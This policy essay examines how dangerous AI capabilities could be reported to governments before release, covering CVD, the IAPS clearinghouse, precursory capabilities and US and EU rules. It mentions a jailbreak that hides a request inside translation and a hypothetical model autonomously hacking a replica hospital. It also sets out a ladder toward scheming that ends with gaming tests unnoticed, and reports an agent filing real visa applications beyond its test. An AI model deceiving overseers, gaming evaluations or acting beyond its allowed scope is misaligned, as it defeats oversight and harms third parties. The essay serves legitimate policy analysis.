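# Reporting Newly Found Dangerous AI Capabilities to Governments Before Release

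## What a capability report is and how it differs from a flaw report

A capability report is a private notice to a government body that an AI model has, or may soon have, a dangerous ability, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. The sender may be the company that trained the model, an outside evaluator working for that company, or an independent researcher. Sending the report before the model or the finding becomes public lets the people who would have to deal with the ability start preparing before anyone who would misuse it has it. Computer-security researchers have long sent private warnings about software faults, and much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from them. That vocabulary only partly fits, because warning about an ability is different from warning about a fault.

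Suppose a tester finds that a new chatbot will answer a forbidden request if she hides it inside a translation exercise. This is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards. She reports it to the company. Its engineers reproduce the trick, train the model to refuse it and add a filter, and a week later the prompt no longer works.

Now suppose the company gives the same tester a copy of the model without the safety training, along with a replica of a hospital's computer network. She gives the model one instruction, to copy a certain file from that network, and leaves it running overnight. By morning it has mapped the machines, found a server running an outdated program, written code to break in through that program, and reached the file. Nothing has malfunctioned. The company can train the public version to refuse such requests, sell it only to vetted customers, or keep it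 off the market. Each of these measures helps, but none removes the ability from the world. The model acquired it from large amounts of code, text and computation, and competitors with similar resources will probably build models that have it too, including some competitors that are less careful about their customers. The people who most need to know about this result run hospital networks, and they may never have used the chatbot.

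The two findings are related, because how serious a jailbreak is depends on what the model can do once the safeguard is bypassed. The translation trick is a nuisance in a weak model but an emergency in the one that broke into the replica hospital. A tester who finds both still has to write two reports, for different readers.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Software security already has a procedure that suits the jailbreak, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a written or unwritten security policy. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles such cases, and it divides the process into steps. The finder of a fault reports it privately to the vendor, the company or person that makes or maintains the product. If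 the vendor does not answer, or if the fault affects many vendors, the finder can bring in a coordinator to run the case. The vendor checks that the report is accurate, ranks it against others in the queue, then writes and tests a patch. The parties wait until the patch is ready, then publish it with the fault so that everyone running the software can install it.

The parties keep a flaw secret until publication, under what security people call an embargo. They agree on its length case by case, and it runs longer for complicated flaws or long supply chains. They keep quiet because if the public learns of a flaw before anyone can fix it, attackers gain and users can do little. They eventually publish because users who never hear of a patch will not install it. The schedule can change if somebody else finds the same flaw independently or if attackers start using it. CERT/CC treats use by attackers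 as a strong reason to speed up.

Several groups have adapted this procedure to AI. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a version with an independent panel to settle disputes. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI developers disclose risks and remedies to one another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common reporting form and gives the broadest definition of what such schemes collect. It defines a flaw as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system.

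That definition requires a violated policy. The jailbreak qualifies, because the company had told its chatbot to refuse. The replica hospital test does not, at least on its face, because the tester asked for a break-in and got one, and a company violates no policy by building such a model unless it has a rule against doing so. Existing reporting systems reflect this definition. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 of them and sorted what each accepts into vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents, with no category for abilities. "Hazard", a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, could stretch to cover one. But the details that developers told the team they need (which model, which version, whether through the website or another company's product) are for repairing a product. A hospital's security staff would want to know other things, such as how much human help the model needed, what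 kinds of network it can get through, and how far behind the next developer is.

| | Flaw report | Capability report |
|---|---|---|
| Who can act | The vendor, then whoever installs the patch | The developer, by limiting access; beyond it, the people who run or protect the likely targets |
| What counts as a fix | A patch, retraining or a filter that stops the fault | Nothing final; defences good enough that the ability does less damage |
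| How long secrecy is useful | Until the patch is ready | Until other models have the ability or word gets out, on a date nobody controls |
| Who is harmed by a leak | Users of the product | Anyone the ability could hurt, including people with no tie to the product |
| What happens with no vendor in control | Volunteers may write a patch, but each user must choose to install it | Nobody can recall the model, so preparing the targets is the main thing left |

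The left-hand column is simplified. Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models, so a flaw can also be an industry-wide problem. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel call for a central office to route reports of such "transferable" flaws to everyone affected. Flaws still differ from capabilities because each company can fix its own product, and once all of them have done so the problem is more or less over.

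The last row of the table mostly concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send in questions, so they can still add a filter or cut off a user after release. The developer of an open-weight model gives up a vendor's control by publishing the weights for anyone to download. People can then run copies on their own machines, alter them, and train the safety rules out of them, and the developer can neither see this nor stop it. A report made before release leaves every option open, including not publishing the weights, but even a day after release the same report is useful for little more than warning the likely targets to prepare.

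### Dual-use capability and uplift

The abilities at issue usually go by the name of dual-use capabilities, because the same skill can protect or harm. A model that finds weaknesses in hospital software is useful to the hospital, if the hospital gets to run it first. The most familiar definition dates from October 2023, when President Biden defined a "dual-use foundation model" in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). It is a large, general-purpose model that performs at a high level, or that someone could easily modify to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. The order gives three examples of how:

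- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets;
- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

A sentence after the list states the difference between a flaw and a capability in legal language. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards to keep users from accessing the dangerous ability. Under this wording, the hospital-breaking model counts even with its refusals switched on, and even if nobody ever finds a jailbreak.

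The definition covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (roughly, the weights), so it oddly excludes a small specialised program for designing proteins, however dangerous its output. The term "dual-use" also fits the last item poorly, since it is hard to think of a protective purpose for evading human control.

The definition also no longer has legal force. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and his own order of June 2026 uses classified tests to select the models it covers by their cyber abilities alone. The terms in the older three-part list are still used, and industry has a similar one. Member companies of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, agreed in March 2025 to share vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of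 concern" as separate categories, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Its *Progress Update* gives weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples of the last category.

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success at a harmful task from using the model, compared with using the tools that person would otherwise have. If *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ the chance without it, uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. Suppose 100 untrained volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure, 50 with a search engine and 50 with a search engine and the model. If 8 of the first group and 20 of the second succeed, the rates are 16% and 40%, and the uplift is 24 percentage points.

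Most arguments about such numbers are really about *p*₀. A model may answer every question about a toxin correctly and still give almost no uplift, because the answers are in a library book. The choice of volunteers also matters, since a tool that greatly improves a beginner's chances may do nothing for a professional. Uplift is a less natural measure for the second item on the list. The model in the replica hospital did the whole job itself, so the sensible comparison is with the time and money a skilled intruder would have needed.

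### Information hazard

A capability report is itself an information hazard, meaning that true information in it could cause harm if the wrong people learned it. The least dangerous information it can contain is the fact that a model can do something harmful, such as break into a hospital network unaided. From this alone, a criminal could learn which company's weights are worth stealing, and a rival developer could learn that the capability is possible. The method is more dangerous, because it includes the instructions and supporting software the tester used to get the result. The product is the most dangerous, such as working attack code or a design for a pathogen.

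Whoever receives the report will want to check it, which requires the method and perhaps the product, so a report safe enough to circulate widely may be too vague to act on. Software security has a milder version of this problem. CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely as more parties share a secret and as they have to keep it longer. Both risks are greater for a capability report. Protecting a country's hospitals, for example, could mean telling a great many of them and keeping the secret while they rebuild their networks, which takes far longer than patching one program. In ordinary disclosure, a flaw is published along with a patch that removes most of the secret's value, but a dangerous capability may never have such a fix.

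### Capabilities, incidents and near-misses

A capability is something a model can do. An incident is something that has already gone wrong, and a near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have caused an incident but did not. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published voluntary practices with narrower definitions, which the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out. They define an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. SI stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in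 official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

If an outsider tricks an agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident, though it may well be an ordinary security breach. The tester's break-in was also instructed, and it took place in a replica, so it was neither an incident nor a near-miss. That could have changed if someone had carelessly left the replica connected to a real hospital's network. If the model had found the connection but the test had ended before the model went through it, that would have been a near-miss. If the model had gone through and begun probing the real hospital, that would have been an incident, even if a firewall had then kept it out.

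In one real case, an incident involved no dangerous capability. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the incident to the government. Filling in a web form is not a dangerous capability, so a system that collected only capability reports would not have covered this case, just as one that collected only incident reports would have missed what happened that night in the replica hospital.

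The two kinds of notice also differ in form. In slides for a government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum defined incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority, after the event, within a set period. News of a capability falls under what the Forum calls information sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions. The Forum adds in an issue brief that a developer may choose to brief an agency on a novel capability, perhaps informally. The Forum is an industry body and this is partly its preference, but it also fairly described US law in September 2026, when CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found no broad requirement for developers to publicly disclose "alarming new capabilities" that had not yet caused concrete harm. In October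 the White House's new AI task force told developers that they must make immediate disclosures, Hoefer reports, but the instruction concerned incidents rather than capabilities.

There are five views on what governments should do about the rest. Some people want governments to set up a clearinghouse that takes in capability reports and passes them to whoever can defend against the capability. Others want to make reporting a legal duty. A third group wants government experts to test models themselves instead of waiting for companies to report. A fourth, more cautious group would collect incidents, because they think an event is easier to define than a capability. A fifth group doesn't trust the government to receive reports, because an agency that learns of a new way to break into networks may prefer to use it.

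## The case for a clearinghouse for capability reports

Supporters of a clearinghouse argue mainly that it would give those at risk more warning. A dangerous ability usually appears first in a few of the most expensive models, and for a while only their developers can use it. Others get the ability when training becomes cheaper, competitors catch up, or someone steals or publishes a model's weights. Hospitals, power companies and vaccine makers have until then to prepare, but they cannot start until someone tells them about the ability.

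The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, made the argument most fully in its June 2024 paper *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. Its researchers asked Congress to create an office that would receive private reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass them to the agencies best able to respond. They started from existing law and literature, then sought feedback from 66 people from governments, AI companies, outside evaluators, think tanks and universities, and revised the design considerably in response. Nobody has run the system they describe, so the evidence for it is expert judgement and a partial analogy with software security.

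An early warning helps only while the people who would misuse a capability either don't know about it or can't get a model that has it. They can learn about it through gossip, spying or a post on social media. They can get access through theft, loose permissions inside a company or the publication of weights, and other developers' progress will probably give them access eventually. IAPS therefore wants to limit the information to very few people, all of whom can act on it.

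Without a reporting channel, people who find a dangerous capability tend to tell either everyone or no one. *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024), a Federation of American Scientists memo that condenses the IAPS paper, gives the examples of an independent researcher who posts the details of an attack method online and a company that keeps quiet because it fears leaking trade secrets or attracting regulators. Companies also can't handle these findings entirely on their own, partly because they lack the classified knowledge about weapons needed to judge how serious a danger is.

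### Four gaps

IAPS found that in 2024 the United States had pieces of such a channel, with four gaps between them.

The evaluation gap was a shortage of good tests. Interviewees doubted that existing tests would catch the dangers they had in mind, and tests built for one company's model were sometimes hard to run on another's. The field also disagreed about which abilities were dangerous enough to matter. So many interviewees raised this point unprompted that IAPS treats it as one of the strongest areas of consensus it found.

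Fear and confusion kept people from reporting dangerous capabilities. Companies worried that an agency would leak their secrets or that a report would damage their reputation. Testers also risked breaking the law. If a model works out classified facts about nuclear weapons, the tester who prompted it may have violated the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, though AI raises new questions about how those laws apply. A chemist may commit a crime by making a controlled substance to check a model's recipe. Employees of AI companies had no whistleblower protection for such reports, and many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Anyone who wanted to report voluntarily would have struggled to find an office responsible for receiving reports.

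The coordination gap was in how the government handled the reports it did receive. Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to send some test results to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls. The order relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that officials had used for limited surveys of the defence industry, which left it open to legal challenge. The bureau was also poorly placed to share what it learned with other agencies on the scale IAPS had in mind.

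The last gap was in defence, where no agency was clearly responsible for models that deceive people or copy themselves onto other machines. By contrast, the Department of Health and Human Services clearly deals with disease, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with break-ins to computer networks.

### From finder to defender

Under the IAPS design, a finder reports to both the model's developer and the coordinator. The finder may be a member of the developer's staff, a contracted evaluator, a government tester or an independent researcher. Because the coordinator is a single office, none of them would have to guess which agency to call. Other channels would stay open, so a company that already knew the right person at the health department could still call that person directly.

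The coordinator's staff identify the kind of danger the evidence concerns, set aside weak reports and send the rest on. Kraprayoon and colleagues estimate that handling between 100 and 1,000 reports would cost $8 million a year, three quarters of it for 15 staff. The number of reports is a guess. IAPS expected 5 to 10 leading companies to run several kinds of test about once a quarter, plus reports from whistleblowers and an unknown number of outsiders.

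Reports would then go to working groups, one for each kind of danger. Each group would include agencies, companies and outside experts, with one agency in the lead. IAPS tentatively assigned biological weapons to Health and Human Services, chemical weapons to Homeland Security, and nuclear and radiological weapons to the National Nuclear Security Administration. CISA would lead on both cyberattacks and political manipulation, and the coordinator would handle autonomous models itself for lack of a better-suited agency. Each group would check the finding, write a response plan and carry it out. If hundreds of lives could be at stake, the finding would also go to the president and the National Security Council.

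Everyone who has been told about the capability keeps quiet in the meantime. IAPS wants deadlines for filing a report but sets none for publication. As precedent, it cites a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack. A software embargo normally ends when the patch is ready, but here somebody would have to decide that the defences were good enough, and IAPS does not say who.

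A report would name the developer and the model, state how sensitive the information is, and list every dangerous-capability test that anyone had run on the model, with the results and the people involved. It would describe the safeguards in place or planned. It would also give the computing power used in training: how much, for how long, on which chips and where. IAPS would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because they are commercially valuable and thieves would want them. This protects companies but makes the warning less informative. Defenders want to know how soon a second developer will reach the same capability, which depends largely on the training method. Without it, the coordinator would have to estimate mostly from the computing power.

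IAPS lists what different defenders could do with such a report:

| Defender | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| Government agencies | Test similar models for the same ability; strengthen vulnerable infrastructure; tighten export controls; gather intelligence on foreign developers; warn allies |
| The model's developer | Limit who can use the model and for what; pause development or release; guard the weights; lend the model and its experts to other defenders |
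| Companies that rent out computing power | Protect weights on their machines; keep records and watch for unreported models; refuse to run a model, or shut it down |
| Other private organisations | Use the model to find and patch software flaws; improve the screening of DNA orders |

In several of the government's entries, IAPS writes that an agency could "request or compel" a company to act. Requesting and compelling are very different powers, and a report gives an agency a reason to use them but does not grant them.

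### Two worked scenarios

In IAPS's cyber scenario, a leading company is partway through training a model when its own tests show that the model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. The company tells the coordinator, which passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms the result, finds it alarming and alerts the National Security Council, while the company tightens security around the model and adds safeguards for its eventual use. Over the longer term, agencies and the company use the model to find and patch flaws in the country's infrastructure, sector by sector. A year later, a hostile state builds a model with similar abilities and attacks, with very little effect.

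This case suits the design best, because the ability that creates the danger can also be used to remedy it. A good outcome still requires a year's lead, a cooperative developer and infrastructure owners who install patches promptly, none of which the coordinator controls.

In the harder, biological scenario, a developer produces a new version of a design tool that users can adapt to propose viral pathogens, and more of its proposals look viable than before. Academic biosecurity researchers discover this while testing the tool before release. If the law requires reporting, the researchers tell the developer, which must tell the coordinator. If the developer fails to report, the researchers can go to the coordinator through a whistleblowing channel. The coordinator sends the case to a working group under the Defense Department or Health and Human Services, and a military laboratory checks the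 finding by experiment.

The tool can also design proteins that do the same harm as known dangerous ones without resembling them. Companies that make DNA to order mostly screen orders for such resemblance, so agencies and researchers help them develop another method. The government might also require each design to carry a signed certificate that describes what the user asked the tool to make, so that the DNA companies could inspect it. Government scientists try using the tool to develop vaccines.

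IAPS supposes that within 6 to 12 months many more people could build a similar model and perhaps publish it. It doesn't say whether the new screening would be ready by then, and this scenario has no epilogue, unlike the cyber one. IAPS describes the tool as open-source in the executive summary, but one of its proposed responses is to restrict the tool to users with institutional affiliations and reasonable purposes, which the developer can do only while it controls the weights. The laboratory check also carries a risk, since testing a pathogen design could create the most dangerous kind of information a report can contain.

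To make either scenario possible, IAPS recommends seven things:

1. Congress should create and fund the coordinator, with stronger reporting requirements and legal protection for those who report.
2. The president or Congress should name the agencies that lead the working groups.
3. Congress should fund the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, so that the government can test models itself or audit companies' tests.
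4. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or a suitable body outside government, should lead work on a common language for reports and for ranking their urgency.
5. Developers should give independent researchers a clear way to report dangerous abilities.
6. Developers should write response plans and get to know the defenders in advance.
7. Developers should work with the groups to identify abilities that would help defenders.

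### Reporting the steps on the way to a danger

Kraprayoon and colleagues compare their proposed office to a fire alarm, which works best for sudden leaps in ability. Several of IAPS's interviewees worried that models could instead improve gradually, with no single version looking alarming enough to report. Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, suggest a way to catch this gradual growth. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, they call for developers to report precursory capabilities, the simpler skills a model must have before it can do something dangerous.

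The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could develop. Pistillo and Stix use the example of a burglar robbing a vault. He needs to be a locksmith, which requires precision and a knowledge of locks, and he must first be able to hold the tools and to see or feel the vault. They call these "but for" skills, because the robbery is impossible without them. Arranged in order, the skills form zones leading up to a red line, beyond which the risk is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

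Their main example is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want from it. In the mildest zone, the model can reason about itself and about others' ability to affect it. Further along, it can reason that it is less likely to achieve its goals if people discover them. Then it can lie about its goals and abilities, and later it can do so under strong oversight. At the red line, it can game tests without anyone noticing.

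Developers would report each of these skills to a government AI safety institute when their tests first found it, before release. The institute would guard the information more closely as the model approached the red line. Pistillo and Stix agree with IAPS that a clearinghouse is necessary, and they want these institutes to serve as one. They regard even the EU's AI Act as slow, because it gives a developer up to two weeks to notify the European Commission that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

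Reports from the mildest zone would be nearly useless, because the capabilities in it have harmless uses as well as dangerous ones, and knowing that a model has them reveals little about the threat it poses. In the scheming example, one of the first entries is that a model can achieve goals, which is something customers want. The middle zones look more promising, since it would be useful to know that a model has begun to lie about its abilities, whatever happened next.

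"But for" is also a strong claim. A model that is poor at finding software flaws might still get into a hospital's network with a stolen password, and a government that watched only for flaw-finding would be falsely reassured. Pistillo and Stix present their example only as an illustration and say that developers need to work out fuller maps together. In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), a short summary of this work, Apollo Research suggested that the Frontier Model Forum lead developers towards a preliminary consensus.

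### What the design takes for granted

IAPS says in a footnote that it does not try to solve the evaluation gap and assumes that methods for testing models exist and will improve. Most of its proposal depends on that assumption. Without a usable test, the finder has nothing to report, the coordinator can't rank reports, and the working group can't confirm them. In the cyber scenario, CISA confirms the result with testing capacity that the third recommendation is supposed to provide. Only the last stage, in which agencies patch networks or improve screening, can go ahead on a credible suspicion.

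The assumption looked doubtful a year later. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced models as "nascent" and notes that unexpected abilities are often discovered only after a system is in use. A report about such an ability can still start the patching, but it comes too late for the developer to withhold the model.

Apollo's zones depend even more on testing because they require a test for every skill along the way. Scheming is especially hard to test for, since a model that can hide its abilities may hide them during the test. This is also the best reason to report the earlier steps toward it, while the tests still work.

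Poor tests weaken the case for a clearinghouse but don't defeat it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls for mandatory capability reporting even though it acknowledges that benchmark results are hard to translate into a level of risk. An office that receives an early warning, even a vague one, can at least ask questions. The drawback is that its 15 staff and the working groups supporting them would spend much of their time on capabilities that turn out not to matter.

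### After the revocation of Executive Order 14110

IAPS took its definition of dangerous abilities from Executive Order 14110 and treated the order's reporting rule as the starting point for a stronger one. President Trump revoked the order seven months after the paper appeared. Kraprayoon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that BIS already received some reports under the order, but the formal rule never took effect. BIS proposed it that September, the Biden administration left office without finalizing it, and Trump's general freeze on new regulations then halted it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* Kraprayoon and colleagues had warned that the next administration might overturn the requirement or that a court might strike it down, which is one reason they wanted Congress to write the duty into law.

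Their view of the danger is also out of date. They proposed a small office because tests of the best models of 2024 gave no immediate cause for concern, and they expected Congress to enlarge it if that changed. By June 2026, Trump had written in the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that advanced AI introduced "new national security considerations".

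That order told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. Its job is to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them and help distribute patches, in voluntary collaboration with industry. This resembles the second half of IAPS's cyber scenario, after the warning has arrived. For the warning, the order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. IAPS's scenario allowed a year between the report and the attack. The order includes nothing comparable to IAPS's biological scenario.

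Other official plans have instead proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, a type of body that is usually run by the private sector and passes security warnings among companies. A group of senators suggested one in 2024. IAPS objected that a centre covering every AI risk would receive too many reports to spot the urgent ones, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan still called for one under Homeland Security. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on hidden loyalties and backdoors in AI systems, the planned centre serves the infrastructure sectors that use AI and leaves out the companies that develop the most advanced models. Most capability reports would come from those companies.

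Hoefer writes that in October 2026 the White House task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. The task force is considering whether to make reporting mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), and has 120 days from 4 October, until the start of February 2027, to send the president its recommendations. A mandatory process would remove some of the confusion IAPS described, but only for incidents. In 2024 Kraprayoon and colleagues thought incident reports valuable but also wanted capability reports, to prevent the worst incidents.

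For now, a clearinghouse would have to rely on voluntary reports. IAPS planned for this and suggested written agreements in which a company promises accurate and complete information and an agency promises to keep it secure and use it only as agreed. Homeland Security already uses such agreements for other purposes. In 2023, several companies made a looser promise to the White House that they would "work toward" sharing information with governments about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" (quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025).

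Their own safety policies are not much firmer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for information sharing because its policy was vaguely worded. That developer says it will "aim to" tell the appropriate authorities if a model reaches a critical level of ability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. A company that trusts its safeguards could decide that the risk is mitigated and report nothing, even if a competitor is about to release the same ability without safeguards.

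## The case for a legal duty to report capabilities

A company that concludes its own safeguards are good enough may well be sincere, but it also profits from that conclusion. Supporters of a legal duty to report therefore expect voluntary reporting to fail, most often when the capability is most dangerous.

Supporters of a legal duty argue that the developer bears the cost of a report while much of the benefit goes to others. Suppose reporting would cost a developer *c*, in staff time, legal risk and possible delay, and bring it a benefit *b*, such as government help in protecting the model's weights. Hospitals and everyone else who could act on the warning would gain *B*. The report is worth making whenever *b* + *B* is larger than *c*, but a company that considers only its own interests will make it only when *b* is larger than *c*. If *c* is $50 million, *b* is $5 million and *B* is $1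 billion, such a company will not report the capability.

Developers also tend to lose more by reporting more dangerous capabilities. An agency will probably leave a product alone if the capability is mildly worrying, but it may step in if the capability is alarming. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's model Fable over a vulnerability whose seriousness people still dispute. LawAI, a legal think tank, writes that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Any developer that finds a dangerous capability in its own model now has to allow for a similar suspension if it reports the finding, while competitors who stay silent keep selling.

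Some developers report voluntarily, and some value a reputation for candour. A voluntary system will get most of its reports from these developers, but they are probably not the ones a government most needs to learn about. The evidence for this argument is indirect, because nobody can count the findings that companies have kept to themselves.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

The first American attempt at a reporting duty was based on the computing power used to train a model. Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. The reports would cover the companies' training plans, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty covered models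 trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

In September 2024, BIS, the department's export-control bureau, proposed a rule that would have turned this into a quarterly survey. A company that had passed the 10²⁶ threshold, or expected to within six months, would notify the bureau, which would send it questions to answer within 30 days. BIS expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies and to take them about 5,000 hours a year in total. Under the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully failed to answer risked a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

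A quarterly survey helps a government keep track of an industry, but it is too slow for urgent warnings. A developer that found a dangerous ability just after answering one round of questions could have waited months to report it. The rule probably took this form partly because the Act's power to survey industry suits a regular questionnaire much better than an emergency hotline. The rule never became final, so nobody found out whether the answers would have been useful.

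### The European Union's notification duty

The EU's AI Act also uses computing power as a test, but it is in force. A company that provides a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The two-week notification period, which Pistillo and Stix thought slow, starts when the model meets the criterion or when the company learns that it will. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the notice can reach the Commission before the model is finished.

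From the notice, officials therefore learn early that a large model exists or soon will, but nothing about its capabilities, such as whether it can hack into a hospital's computers. The company may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and would then have to discuss what the model can do. Otherwise the Commission adds the model to a public list, and the company takes on further duties, including testing the model and reducing its risks.

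The Act's voluntary code of practice comes closer to capability reporting. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's risks, including their evaluation results, before they put the model on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

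### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Despite its name, the bill closest to a duty to report capabilities is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June 2026 and described it as an early-warning mechanism, according to PYMNTS. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers. A covered developer would then have seven days to file a report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that "reportable activity" had occurred. Three kinds of ability count:

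- an ability that could materially help someone attack important software or infrastructure, at a scale, speed or level of sophistication that could seriously endanger national security or public safety;
- an ability that could give people chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons they could not otherwise have developed, acquired or used, with similarly serious risks;
- an ability, shown "when unprompted", to speed up or automate AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or safety.

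The bill requires a dangerous ability to be reported even if it has harmed no one and the model is not on sale. The model that broke into the replica hospital would very probably qualify. The bill also covers attempts by a model to escape human control, thefts of weights, and near-misses in which only luck prevented harm. Attempts to escape control are exempt if they appear only in a test designed to provoke them, but weapons and cyber abilities must be reported even if they appear only in the laboratory.

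Some of the wording needs work. The seven-day deadline is harder to apply to a capability than to an incident, because a capability doesn't occur on a particular date. The replica hospital test ended one morning, but the company might spend weeks deciding whether the result was real, and the seven days would start only when it reasonably believed so. The phrase "when unprompted" is even odder. It could exclude most of the evidence that matters, because engineers who use a model to speed up their research normally begin by giving it instructions.

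Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving a report that presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. The bill doesn't list evidence that a model can improve itself as a trigger for this notice, although Moran's press release, printed in the Gladewater Mirror, says such evidence would be included. An early warning should come before a risk is imminent, but a report of self-improvement would go to Congress within 48 hours only if the risk was already imminent or ongoing.

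Moran tries to reduce the legal risk of reporting as well as punish silence. A developer that fails to report would face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation. If it does report, nobody could use the report as evidence against it in a lawsuit or prosecution, and no government could use the information to regulate it or bring an enforcement action. Commerce could still use a report to enforce the reporting duty itself, and a court could still hold the developer liable based on evidence from other sources.

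In the earlier arithmetic, the penalty makes not reporting more expensive and the protections reduce *c*, though perhaps not the largest part of it. Agencies could still use a report "to respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety, and forcing a company to withdraw a model could count as either mitigating a risk or regulating the company. Until a court or Congress settled the question, a developer's lawyers would have to assume that a report might lead to another Fable.

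### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives is far more ambitious, but it would not directly require developers to report a dangerous ability. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident" to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, and 24 hours to tell law enforcement if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

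Four things count as critical safety incidents: someone gaining unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that three of the four require no harm, and that the deadline for reporting is 72 hours, down from 15 days in an earlier draft. But all four are events, and the tester at the replica hospital would have none to report because the model did as she asked.

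The government could learn of her result by slower routes. Developers above a certain size would send the under secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models inside the company. These summaries are the bill's nearest equivalent to a capability report before release. All frontier developers would also publish their risk assessments and results for each new model, and give the under secretary an unredacted copy of anything they had blacked out. They could do this on the day of release, which would give the government no advance warning.

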